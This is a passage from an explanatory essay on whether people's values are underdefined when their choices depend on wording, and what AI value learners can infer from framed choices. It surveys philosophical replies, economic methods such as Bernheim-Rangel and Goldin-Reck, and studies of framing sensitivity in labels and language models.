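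Armstrong treats picking a wording as itself a value judgement. Armstrong considers whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values, replies "do you want it to?", and adds that people will probably decide this while sober. Choosing to count only first answers, or only calm ones, is also a value judgement. But people might agree on such a rule and give stable answers under it. That would count against the second step, because there would then be a reason to prefer one way of asking over the others.

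### Opinions as strategies

Kaj Sotala agrees that people's values are underdefined but doesn't think the poll shows it. In Sotala's model, the mind has two layers. One is a learning process, mostly unconscious, that seeks certain rewards. The other is the conscious self, with opinions and tastes that the learning process has shaped because they seemed to work. On this view, an opinion about foreign reporters is a strategy for reaching a deeper aim, such as safety or acceptance. Changing the order of the questions changes the information people consider when they pick the strategy, but not the aim.

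If a student refuses to do what an adviser calls "cheating" only because they want to keep their classmates' respect, the adviser's word changes how they pursue that respect but not their wish for it.

Sotala gives the example of a person who believes there should be as much cheesecake as possible because part of their brain has linked cheesecake to feeling safe. An AI that took this belief at face value would fill the world with cheesecake, and the person still wouldn't feel safe. This is a serious problem for any plan, including Armstrong's, to build a person's values from the preferences they are aware of.

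The deeper layer may not be a better guide to what a person values, though, and Sotala admits to being confused about this. A process that only seeks rewards has no concept of fairness or even of survival, so it isn't clear that it has values at all. A person may also reasonably side with their conscious self. Someone who sincerely cares about honesty need not stop caring when they learn that they first did so as a way to be liked. Choosing which layer to serve requires a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as a person's values, which observing behaviour can't settle.

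Sotala's view can be tested. If the student's opinion is a strategy for winning respect, it should change when respect is no longer at stake. An experimenter could assure students that nobody will ever know whether they used the software. If the word "cheating" then lost its effect, that would support Sotala's view. If students still refused to use the software, that would suggest that they care about fairness itself, or at least no longer need the reward. The polls on reporters didn't include such a test.

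### Values that people compute badly

Commenting on Armstrong's definitions, zulupineapple offers a simpler explanation. People find it hard to predict and evaluate consequences, so they make rough estimates, which are easy to manipulate. If someone could live for a while in the world where they chose A and then in the world where they chose B, their preference would become much more certain and harder to manipulate.

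Survey research describes a process that could work this way. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) argues that a person answers a question by interpreting it, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, applying them, and reporting the result. An earlier question can affect which beliefs come to mind.

Suppose four things matter to the student: better marks (+5), a free evening (+2), unfairness to others (−4) and learning less of the subject (−2). The total is +1. After hearing "optimising", the student thinks only of the marks and the evening and gets +7, but after hearing "cheating", the student thinks only of the unfairness and the lost learning and gets −6. If the numbers were fixed beforehand, the student's value was +1 all along, and "cheating" led the student to misjudge the choice as bad overall. If the word also changes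 the numbers, the student had no single total before hearing it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends an approach that fits this reply, which is to treat many apparent errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. A learner would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought, and link a person's preferences to how they would act if they were more reflective and better informed. It would still need assumptions about how people go wrong, because Armstrong and a colleague have proved that a learner can't separate a person's errors from their aims using behaviour alone.

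Living both lives might not settle the matter either. A year among enthusiastic users of the software could change a student's priorities, and a year among its critics could change them in the opposite direction. The order of the two years might then matter as much as the order of two questions.

The reply would gain support if people who had more time and information moved towards the same answer, whichever word they heard first. There is some evidence for this. DeKay found that giving people complete descriptions of risky choices shrank the framing effect but did not remove it. Jenke and King report that people who were preoccupied with something else changed their answers more often, including on abortion, which suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from poor attention. They couldn't confirm this, because all their attempts to make people's minds wander failed. However, Stark and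 colleagues found that education did not make people less susceptible to question order effects, though years of schooling are a crude measure of how carefully someone thinks about a survey.

### Preferences as parts of a model

Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, doubts that the learner has a fixed fact to discover. Steiner sees preferences as part of the models people build to understand themselves and one another. Two observers can agree on everything a reluctant addict does and still disagree about whether the addict "wants" heroin, because one models the craving as a want and the other models it as something that happens to the addict.

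Steiner calls a preference "competent" if assuming it helps to predict what someone will do across many situations. A person who takes two bananas over one at any hour, however the offer is worded, has a competent preference. If someone's choice depends on which argument they read first, the preference is much less competent. One way to measure competence is to take how much assuming the preference improves predictions and subtract how complicated that assumption is.

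Suppose the student gives twenty verdicts on the software, ten after hearing it called "cheating" and ten after hearing it called "optimising", and disapproves every time in the first case and approves every time in the second. A model in which the student has a fixed view of the software predicts only half the verdicts correctly. A model in which the student cares about honesty and marks, and trusts the adviser to say which is at stake, predicts all twenty but needs one extra rule. So including the student's honesty in the model helps predict the verdicts, while including a settled view on the software doesn't. Whether the student "had a value" is then a matter of degree, and the answer can differ for each value.

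Steiner recognises that prediction is not enough, because people may care deeply about something they are still unsure of. The best predictive model might also describe the student as having reflexes but no preferences. Steiner therefore wants a learner to find out how people want to be modelled, which involves their meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them). The addict may want others to see the craving as an affliction, and the student may want an AI to ignore any verdict that depended on a single word.

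The learner has to ask about those too, and the wording of that question could sway the answer. Armstrong thinks most people's opinions at this level are even more open to random influence, because they have hardly thought about them. Researchers could test the disagreement by asking people, in several wordings, how an AI should treat their inconsistent answers. Steiner's proposal would look much stronger if the replies varied less with the wording than people's opinions on the original issue do. The replies may not be fully independent of those opinions, though the evidence for this is slight. When McKenzie and colleagues asked people how reasonable it was to answer the two versions of the disease problem differently, those who had done so themselves found it more reasonable.

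### Values that are richer than preferences

Armstrong treats values, preferences and morals as the same thing at the basic level, since each ranks one state of affairs or course of action above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this. In their view a preference is only an ordering of two options, and people construct it from reasons and from thick concepts such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

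1. Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each concept that seems relevant.
2. Commensurate: the person weighs these judgements against one another and forms a ranking where possible.
3. Decide: the person acts on the ranking, even if it is incomplete.

The student may have cared for years about honesty and doing well, and so have had values before meeting the adviser. But the student had no preference about the software, having never judged it by those concepts or weighed the results. An adviser's word could affect which concepts the student applies or how the student weighs them. On this account, the poll on reporters shows that people had not yet weighed press freedom against security, even if they already cared about both.

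This removes part of the disagreement with Armstrong, who also thinks that people brought soft versions of both values to the poll. But the gap remains, because to judge the software by honesty, the student has to decide whether using it is dishonest, and no earlier case settles that. The concept of honesty may be as underdefined here as the preference is.

The account would gain support if people's reasons stayed the same while their verdicts changed. Students who heard "cheating" and students who heard "optimising" would then name the same considerations and agree about which count for and against the software, but weigh them differently. If the two groups didn't recognise each other's reasons, it would be harder to say they had started with the same values.

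Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for cases in which the second stage produces no ranking. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may prefer neither, without finding the two equally good. A small improvement to one option can show whether a person values both equally. If the student were indifferent between using the software and doing without it, a discount should be enough to make them choose the software. If the student is still undecided after the discount, they did not value the two options equally, and a learner that gives both the same number misrepresents the student's preferences.

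## What can be inferred when choices depend on the description

Most value learners have to give the software a number, whether or not the student ever had a settled view of it. Suppose the student faces the same choice before many exams. When the adviser says "cheating", the student accepts the software 20% of the time, and when the adviser says "optimising", 80% of the time. Let A again be revising with the software and B revising without it. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round gives the difference in value that would produce a given rate of acceptance:

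u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the share of occasions on which the student accepts, and ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes the exponential function. The difference is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39, for "cheating" and ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about +1.39, for "optimising".

### The mix of wordings sets the learned value

A learner that doesn't record the word must pool the answers. If each word accounts for half of the data, the student accepts half the time overall, and the learned difference is 0. If 90% of the data come from conversations in which the adviser said "optimising", overall acceptance is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and the learned difference is about +1.05.

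| Share of the data with "optimising" | Overall acceptance | Learned u(A) − u(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 10% | 26% | −1.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | +1.05 |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |

The student is the same in every row, but the AI's advice depends on which word was more common in its data.

Collecting more answers doesn't help, because it only shrinks the usual margin of error around +1.05, from about 0.45 either way with 100 answers to under 0.05 with 10,000.

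The learner also gets no warning that something is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard noise assumption can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the person doesn't choose in the assumed way, the learner still infers a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's. In the exam example, a difference of +1.05 predicts the overall acceptance rate perfectly until the mix of words changes.

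A similar problem arises when the answers come from different people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a reward model trained on pooled answers follows some rule for combining people's preferences, even if nobody chose that rule. The standard method can resemble a Borda count, a voting system that scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it. When the same choice is described in different words, the learner also combines conflicting answers by a rule nobody chose, weighting each wording by its share of the data.

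### Three models of the same answers

A learner that does record the word can predict both acceptance rates, but it still has to explain the gap between them. It could split the difference seen under each word into two parts:

observed difference = v + f

v is how much the student values the software compared with revising without it, and f is the push from the word. Each row of this table fits the data exactly.

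| Model | v | Push from "cheating" | Push from "optimising" | What an AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frame is noise | 0 | −1.39 | +1.39 | Treat the student as indifferent and let cost or convenience decide |
| The frame is a bias, and "cheating" distorts | +1.39 | −2.77 | 0 | Recommend the software, even to a student who has just refused it |
| The frame is a bias, and "optimising" distorts | −1.39 | 0 | +2.77 | Advise against the software, even if the student has just accepted it |
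| The frame changes the value | −1.39 after "cheating", +1.39 after "optimising" | 0 | 0 | Go by whichever value the student now has |

Any fixed v can produce the same answers if the push from "cheating" is −1.39 − v and the push from "optimising" is 1.39 − v. The learner observes two rates but has three unknowns (v and the two pushes), so it can't work out v without a further assumption.

Researchers who treat the frame as noise usually vary the presentation and combine the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two outcomes labelled A and B, and repeated each question with the outcomes swapped. A model that answered "A" both times counted as indifferent. Counting these answers as indifference made the fitted values better at predicting choices set aside for testing, which Mazeika and colleagues take as strong evidence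 that always answering "A" is how such models express indifference.

Averaging works well for order because two outcomes have only two orders, and using both equally favours neither outcome. But nobody has a complete list of the words for using prediction software, so an average over descriptions depends on which words the researcher thought of. If the researcher adds "revising efficiently", and the student accepts 80% of the time under that name too, average acceptance rises from 50% to 60% and the learned difference from 0 to +0.41.

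Treating the frame as a bias requires deciding which word distorts the person's choices. Even "optimising" conveys slight approval, so a researcher can't assume that only "cheating" distorts them.

If the frame, here the word "cheating" or "optimising", changes what a student values, then a student who answers differently under each word isn't mistaken either time. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues that frames matter for judging people's welfare, even though people don't control the frame at the moment they choose. An AI that accepts this can serve each student according to the values they have now. But it can't tell whether an adviser who said "cheating" left the student better or worse off, because it has no measure of the student's good that doesn't depend on which word the adviser used.

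Evidence beyond the original choices would help. The student might stop refusing after learning that the adviser had picked the word by tossing a coin, which would look like correcting an error. But telling the student about the coin toss also presents the choice in a new way, and that might have changed the student's values again.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from errors

More observation cannot remove this difficulty, even for a learner that prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reached this conclusion by dividing a person into a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Together, R and p must produce the person's policy, which is what the person would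 do in every situation and under every wording. The paper assumes the learner already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the problem with a simple machine. The machine keeps pressing button 0 until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing button 1 until the outsider presses the switch again. That is its entire program, and at least three accounts of its goals fit:

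- Its goal is to press button 0, and the switch overrides that goal, as forced brain surgery might in a person.
- Its goal is to press button 1, and the switch frees it from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation.
- The switch changes which button it is rewarded for pressing.

The adviser's word could work like the switch. Suppose a student happily uses the software but stops when the adviser calls it "cheating". The word may have overridden what the student wanted, freed the student from pressure to keep up with classmates, or changed what the student wanted.

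Someone might hope to exclude the strange explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. To see how this turns out, take a student who always refuses after "cheating" and always accepts after "optimising". All these pairs produce that behaviour:

| What the student wants | How the student chooses | What an AI serving those wants would do |
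|---|---|---|
| Good marks and fair exams | Pursues both, but the word affects which one comes to mind | Weigh marks against fairness |
| Nothing, since all outcomes are equally good | Refuses after "cheating" and accepts after "optimising", whatever they want | Anything at all |
| To refuse after "cheating" and accept after "optimising" | Always picks the action that brings the most reward | Keep the student reacting to the words in this way |
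| Bad marks and unfair exams | Pursues the opposite of what they want, with the same lapses as in the first row | Lower the student's marks and make exams less fair |

The proof that simplicity doesn't exclude the odd pairs has three steps:

1. A program that produces any fitting pair can also produce the policy with a few more instructions, by running the planner on the reward function.
2. From the policy, a few more instructions produce the pair in which the student wants nothing. The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and follows the policy. The pair in which the student wants exactly what they do is just as easy to build, with a reward of 1 for each action in the policy and 0 for every other action.
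3. These two pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair, however complicated the person is.

If the simplest pair takes a program of a million bits and the conversion takes 200 more, the pair in which the student wants nothing takes at most 1,000,200 bits. Making the student want bad marks and unfair exams instead of good marks and fair ones also adds little to the program's length. It takes one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner, and the two cancel out.

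The proof shows that the odd pairs are nearly as simple as any other, but Armstrong and Mindermann only argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is more complex. A sensible account of a person must specify the size of every bias. For example, it must explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's judgement can depend on the order of the questions, so the student can't reliably tell which of that person's two answers was the mistake.

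Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions to learn a person's values. They compare this result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Without such assumptions, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the AI's conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Replies to the theorem

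The proof doesn't exclude the possibility that the sensible pair, though complicated, is the simplest one. Human behaviour is complicated too, and perhaps the shortest program that reproduces it contains something like goals and a way of pursuing them. The reversed version would then be longer because of two unnecessary minus signs. But the difference would be only a few instructions, and its size would depend on the programming language used to measure length. That seems a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants good marks or bad ones.

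Another objection is that the argument would also discredit physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, and anyone could replace the laws with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happened. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. A defender of the theorem can answer that a physicist who only wants predictions doesn't need to separate laws from starting conditions, but a value learner must separate wants from mistakes because the AI will pursue only the wants. The critic may respond that physicists also need the separation, to work out what would have happened if things had started differently. The comparison weakens the claim that simplicity must fail, but it gives no reason to expect that a brain contains a reward function as distinct from the rest of the brain as the laws of physics are from the starting conditions.

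People also seem to be quite good at working out what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. If so, the practical task is to find out what these assumptions are and build them into the learner.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could supply more evidence. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. An observer who could follow the steps in Alice's reasoning could tell the goals apart, but only if the observer knew what each step stood for, and nobody can simply observe that directly in a human brain.

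*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the theorem and proposes giving the learner examples in which the reward is already known, so that it can learn how behaviour relates to reward and apply this to new cases. Researchers could label some moves "cheating" in games that students play for points, and measure how many points the students give up to avoid those moves. The learner could then correct the student's answers about the software by that amount.

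This correction would only work if the word had the same effect in a game as in real life. A student may avoid a "cheating" move in a game because cheating is wrong, not because the word misled them. In that case, the correction would remove part of the value the learner was meant to infer.

### Recording the frame

Some economists try to learn what they can from framed choices without first describing the mind that makes them. In Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, a choice depends on both the available options and the frame. If S is the set of options and f is the frame, c(S, f) is the option the person picks. For a student who always follows the adviser's word:

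c({A, B}, "cheating") = B

c({A, B}, "optimising") = A

A learner that ignores the frame can learn only that the student sometimes picks A and sometimes B. Another of their examples shows how much information this can lose. Suppose a shopper multiplies the appeal of each product by the number of advertisements for it and buys the product with the highest score. Enough advertising can make the shopper buy any product, so an observer can't infer the shopper's tastes from a list of purchases alone. If the list also includes the number of advertisements for each product, the observer might find that the shopper chooses one jam over another only when it has more than one and a half times as many advertisements. This would mean that the shopper finds the other jam one and a half times as appealing.

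The observer could work this out only by knowing the shopper's rule, because tastes and habits can otherwise look alike. Salant and Rubinstein also describe a person who considers only the first few options that catch their attention and picks the best of those. An observer who doesn't know how many the person considered can't tell which options the person likes and which are merely easy to notice.

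They define a frame as information that affects a choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. By this definition, a matchmaker who recommends the same man to one woman and not to another isn't showing a framing effect, because these would be different matches. Likewise, if the student learns from the word "cheating" that the examiners forbid the software, the word isn't a frame, because the student faces a different choice after hearing it. A learner therefore has to decide which information is relevant before it can use this approach, and it can't determine that from the record of choices.

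### Keeping the rankings that no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule for ranking options when a person's choices conflict. Option A ranks above option B only if the person never picks B when A is available, under any of the frames that count. All other pairs stay undecided.

Let C be revising from a stolen exam paper, and suppose the student ranks the options like this:

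| Adviser's word for the software | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | B, no software | A, software | C, stolen paper |
| "Optimising" | A, software | B, no software | C, stolen paper |

Under the rule, A and B both rank above C but are not ranked against each other. An AI could safely refuse to help with the stolen paper but would have no basis for recommending the software or advising against it. Pooling equal numbers of answers under each word also puts neither A nor B ahead, but it treats the student as indifferent between them. The rule leaves open how the student would choose between them without the adviser's word.

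The rule can also narrow down an amount. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $12 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and up to $30 after seeing a high one. Whichever number they saw, the shopper would buy the wine at $10 and refuse it at $35. The number changes the decision only at prices between $12 and $30, so the shopper's choices at other prices are still useful despite this arbitrary influence.

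Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. The drawback of this caution is that each new frame can remove rankings but never add any, so enough clever descriptions might leave no rankings at all. For example, if someone describes the stolen paper as "levelling the playing field" and the student then prefers it to revising without the software, the ranking of B above C disappears.

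Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made while someone was confusing or manipulating the person. If the software company paid the adviser to say "optimising", excluding that conversation leaves only the refusal, which ranks B above A. An analyst who thinks "cheating" was an unfair accusation could exclude the conversation that used that word instead, which would rank A above B. They accept that patterns of choice can't settle such disputes and want analysts to state and justify their reasons for excluding anything.

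Analysts must also separate the frame from the option itself. The paper suggests asking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the choice for the person. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, but a random number the buyer saw just before choosing no longer matters. By this test, the adviser's remark is part of the frame. But if classmates would go on calling the student a cheat for choosing the software, that is part of the option.

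The word "never" makes the rule hard to apply in practice. The student in the opening example accepts the software 20% of the time even after hearing "cheating". If the same student picks the stolen paper even once in a thousand times, the rule can no longer rank anything above it. A learner could ignore rare choices, but it would then have to assume which choices are mistakes.

### People whose choices don't depend on the frame

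In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) point out that analysts usually see each person choose under only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices would have changed under the other. Their method estimates how many people would choose the same way under either frame, and what those people prefer.

Suppose now that the acceptance rates come from 100 different people. A coin toss decides which word each person hears, and 20% accept after "cheating" and 80% after "optimising". Suppose also that anyone who would accept the software when the adviser calls it "cheating" would also accept it when the adviser calls it "optimising". Then 20 of the 100 would accept under either word, and another 20 would refuse under either word, since 20% refuse even after "optimising". The other 60 would accept only if the adviser said "optimising".

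The share of consistent people who prefer the software is:

P(accept | "cheating") / (P(accept | "cheating") + P(refuse | "optimising"))

Here that is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 50%, the same as the result of pooling. But the methods often disagree. If 10% had accepted after "cheating" and 50% after "optimising", pooling would give 30%. Among consistent people, 10% of the total would always accept and 50% would always refuse, so only about 17% of the consistent group would prefer the software. Pooling moves the result towards one half because it includes the people who follow the word. Goldin and Reck note that if voters saw randomly varied wordings, this could change the outcome of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

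The calculation assumes that people's preferences are the same under both words, which rules out the possibility that "cheating" changed what they value. It also assumes that people who choose the same way under both words choose what they really prefer. If everyone who refuses the software under both words does so because they wrongly believe it doesn't work, the calculation will treat the refusals as their preference.

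The assumption that nobody moves against the word matters a great deal here. Some students might accept the software because an adviser called it cheating and they enjoy breaking rules, yet refuse it when it sounds like something from a management course. Every row of this table would produce the same acceptance rates of 20% and 80%:

| Move against the word | Always accept | Always refuse | Follow the word |
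|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The row with 4 is what we would expect if all 100 people were like the student in the opening example and decided at random each time, with a 20% chance of accepting under one word and an 80% chance under the other. About 16 of them would accept under both words by chance (0.2 × 0.8 = 16%), even though their views are no firmer than anyone else's. In the last row, nobody is consistent.

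The exam figures are the worst case for the method, because the share who accept after "cheating" equals the share who refuse after "optimising". Without the assumption about the direction of the effect, they give no information about what the group prefers. Less symmetrical figures are more informative. For example, Goldin and Reck imagine that 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. Even if some customers react against the default, at least 53% of the consistent ones must prefer to share their data.

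In the exam example, even if nobody switches their choice in the opposite direction to the one the word encourages, the preferences of the 60 followers remain unknown. If all of them would rather do without the software, 20% of the whole group prefer it, and if all of them want it, 80% do. Someone who thinks the followers' values are underdefined could stop there. To narrow that range, an analyst has to assume that the followers resemble some of the consistent people.

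Suppose 30 of the 100 have sat many exams and 70 are new to them:

| Group | Always accept | Always refuse | Follow the word | Consistent people who prefer the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 experienced students | 15 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 70 new students | 5 | 15 | 50 | 25% |

If the followers in each group want the same things as the consistent people in that group, 75% of the 30 and 25% of the 70 prefer the software, or 40 people in 100. The estimate would be 50 if the analyst ignored experience. The estimate of 40 depends on the assumption that experience accounts for the relevant difference between followers and everyone else.

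An experimenter could also make some people easier to influence, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. The experimenter could then learn something about the people between the firmest and the most easily led, whose choices would begin to depend on the description. This assumes that the memory task changes how people decide but not what they prefer.

Goldin and Reck applied their methods to company pension plans, some of which enrolled employees automatically while others required them to sign up. A large majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. But employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted a pension, so the consistent employees weren't representative of all employees.

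Even a good estimate for the group doesn't show what one new student prefers. That student may have firm views or be like the 60 who follow the adviser. The AI could ask the student about the software under both names, but Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see the frames may affect their choices.

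## What language models learn from differently worded data

A developer training a language model has thousands of texts with people's verdicts attached, far more information than a learner that fits one number to the student's answers. The wording of those texts can change both the verdicts people give and what the model generalises from them. A model that has read about a student refusing everything called "cheating" may have learned a concern for fairness, or only to reject anything described with that word.

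### The same texts, labelled five ways

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how people's labels affect the trained model. The researchers had 917 Americans mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person one of five layouts, all with the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
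|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each of the five sets of labels, using BERT, a small language model, and ran the classifiers on the same new tweets. Their agreement on offensive language ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The classifier trained on the single-screen labels differed most from the others.

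Different people labelled the tweets in each group, and nobody trained two classifiers on separate labels from the same layout, so some of this disagreement might have appeared without any change of layout. The experiment also changed the screens and the order of the questions but not their wording. In the more recent work on human feedback described earlier, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a small effect when they reworded the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues found large gaps between ratings of reworded prompts.

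Kern and colleagues point out that the layout adds noise if each tweet has a correct label, but changes the concept the classifier learns if the labels from different layouts are equally valid. The student's acceptance rates raised the same choice between readings, and more tweets wouldn't settle it here either. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in one dataset, so that at least no single design determines the result. The result would still depend on which layouts the developer included and how often, just as the pooled value of the software depended on the mix of words.

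### Does a model pick up the value or the surface?

Suppose a model learns from a fixed record of a student's choices, in which the student refused only unfair practices, all called "cheating", and accepted only fair ones, all called "optimising". The record fits both a student who cares about fairness and one who merely dislikes the word "cheating". To find out which of these the model has learned, a tester could ask it whether the student would choose an unfair practice called "optimising" or a fair one called "cheating".

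In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this design with other features. They showed language models a series of choices that an invented user had made between AI tools. In one series, the user always preferred a tool that avoided harming people and adapted to its users over a tool that corrected its past errors and never adapted. The researchers call avoiding harm and correcting errors deep values, and adapting or not adapting a shallow preference. They then swapped the pairing, so the tool that avoided harm no longer adapted and the one that corrected its errors did. The model had to predict which tool the user would pick.

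The "deep value generalisation rate" is the share of predictions that follow the value. Guessing would give 50%. The nine models averaged 30%, and all scored below 50%.

| Model | Asked to reason step by step | Plain question | Told to go by the deep value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21% | 35% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 30% | 34% | 37% |
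| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 23% | 27% |

Showing a model 40 choices instead of a handful made almost no difference, as expected, since each extra example fits both explanations equally well. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Reasoning step by step also lowered the scores, apparently because the models' written reasoning kept mentioning the surface features.

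The models were not obviously wrong. Someone who always chose harmless, adaptive tools may have wanted them because they were adaptive, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always the reasonable answer. But the models in the last column of the table were told to go by the value and still mostly followed the surface feature, which weakens this defence. They did well in a separate check that told them which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices.

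In a similar check, people who were told which value the user held predicted the matching option 91% of the time. That task was easier than the one the models faced, so the result doesn't show that people would have been better at inferring the value. The models only read the examples in a prompt, and a model trained on such choices might generalise differently. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

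### Values described as actions or as constraints

Wording also affects how far training on a value carries over to other tasks. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 short statements for *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. The statements express ten values, such as security, benevolence and conformity, from a widely used list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers asked three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to rate the statements from 1 to 6. Then they trained copies of each model to give the lowest rating to statements about one value and keep their other ratings unchanged.

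The training lowered the models' survey ratings of new statements about the chosen value by more than two points on average. To see whether anything else had changed, the researchers gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a person who has only just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to judge the refusal wrong.

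The verdicts moved in the expected direction for most values but not for conformity, even though the models' ratings of conformity had dropped. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three quarters of the conformity statements used words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while statements about most other values more often used words of action, such as "choose" and "pursue". They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as actions and some of the others as constraints, then repeated the training.

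The table shows how far the verdicts moved towards those of someone who cares less about the value. Negative numbers mean they moved the other way.

| Value and rewriting | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, from constraint to action | −3.6 to +3.6 | −2.4 to +2.8 | −3.0 to +2.0 |
| Benevolence, from action to constraint | +3.5 to −0.6 | +9.0 to +1.3 | +14.0 to +10.4 |
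| Universalism, from action to constraint | +3.6 to −0.2 | +8.2 to +2.2 | +14.6 to −11.8 |

All nine results moved in the direction the researchers had predicted, but it is less clear that the rewriting preserved the meaning. One statement about self-direction began as "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies." The rewritten version says that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated. Someone whose parents set their goals could agree with that version, so it loses part of what self-direction means. GPT-4o also labelled each Reddit post with the value it was about, although two people who checked a sample found most of the labels reasonable.

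Even with that doubt, the conformity result suggests that asking a model about its values may be an unreliable way to check them, because the survey answers changed as intended but the verdicts on real quarrels did not.

### Models as labellers

Developers can also use language models to do some of the labelling. When Kern and colleagues wrote about this in 2023, nobody knew whether models would be as sensitive to task design as people are. Later tests show that models are sensitive to wording, though some of the headline figures are hard to interpret without a comparison.

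Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a test from about 24,000 two-option decisions, such as which patient to treat first or which side should win a court case. They rewrote each case to favour the option the model had at first rejected. Some versions retold the case in the language of a particular value, some stressed short-term or long-term consequences, and some made one option more vivid. On average, the model changed its decision 28.6% of the time.

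Models also change their answers after a plain paraphrase with no slant at all. The researchers measured this too, and the averages for the three main models, calculated from their figures, look like this:

| Change to the case | Decision flipped | Flipped after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Retold in the language of a value | 41% | 20% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
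| More vivid option | 13% | 15% |

Vividness had no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase, while the value-laden retelling roughly doubled the number of flipped decisions. That retelling is the closest of the three to swapping "optimising" for "cheating", and it raises the same doubt about whether only the description has changed. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Hwang and colleagues treat the facts as identical, but a reader who knows only the second version has no reason to think the post is harmful. A model that changes its decision may therefore be responding sensibly to a different claim.

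Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report a much larger effect of wording. They asked 82 models to vote for A or B in an imaginary ballot where those who choose B die unless enough others choose it too. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt included "If you choose option A, you will survive", but in 68.8% when it was worded to emphasise that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's rose only from 25% to 35%.

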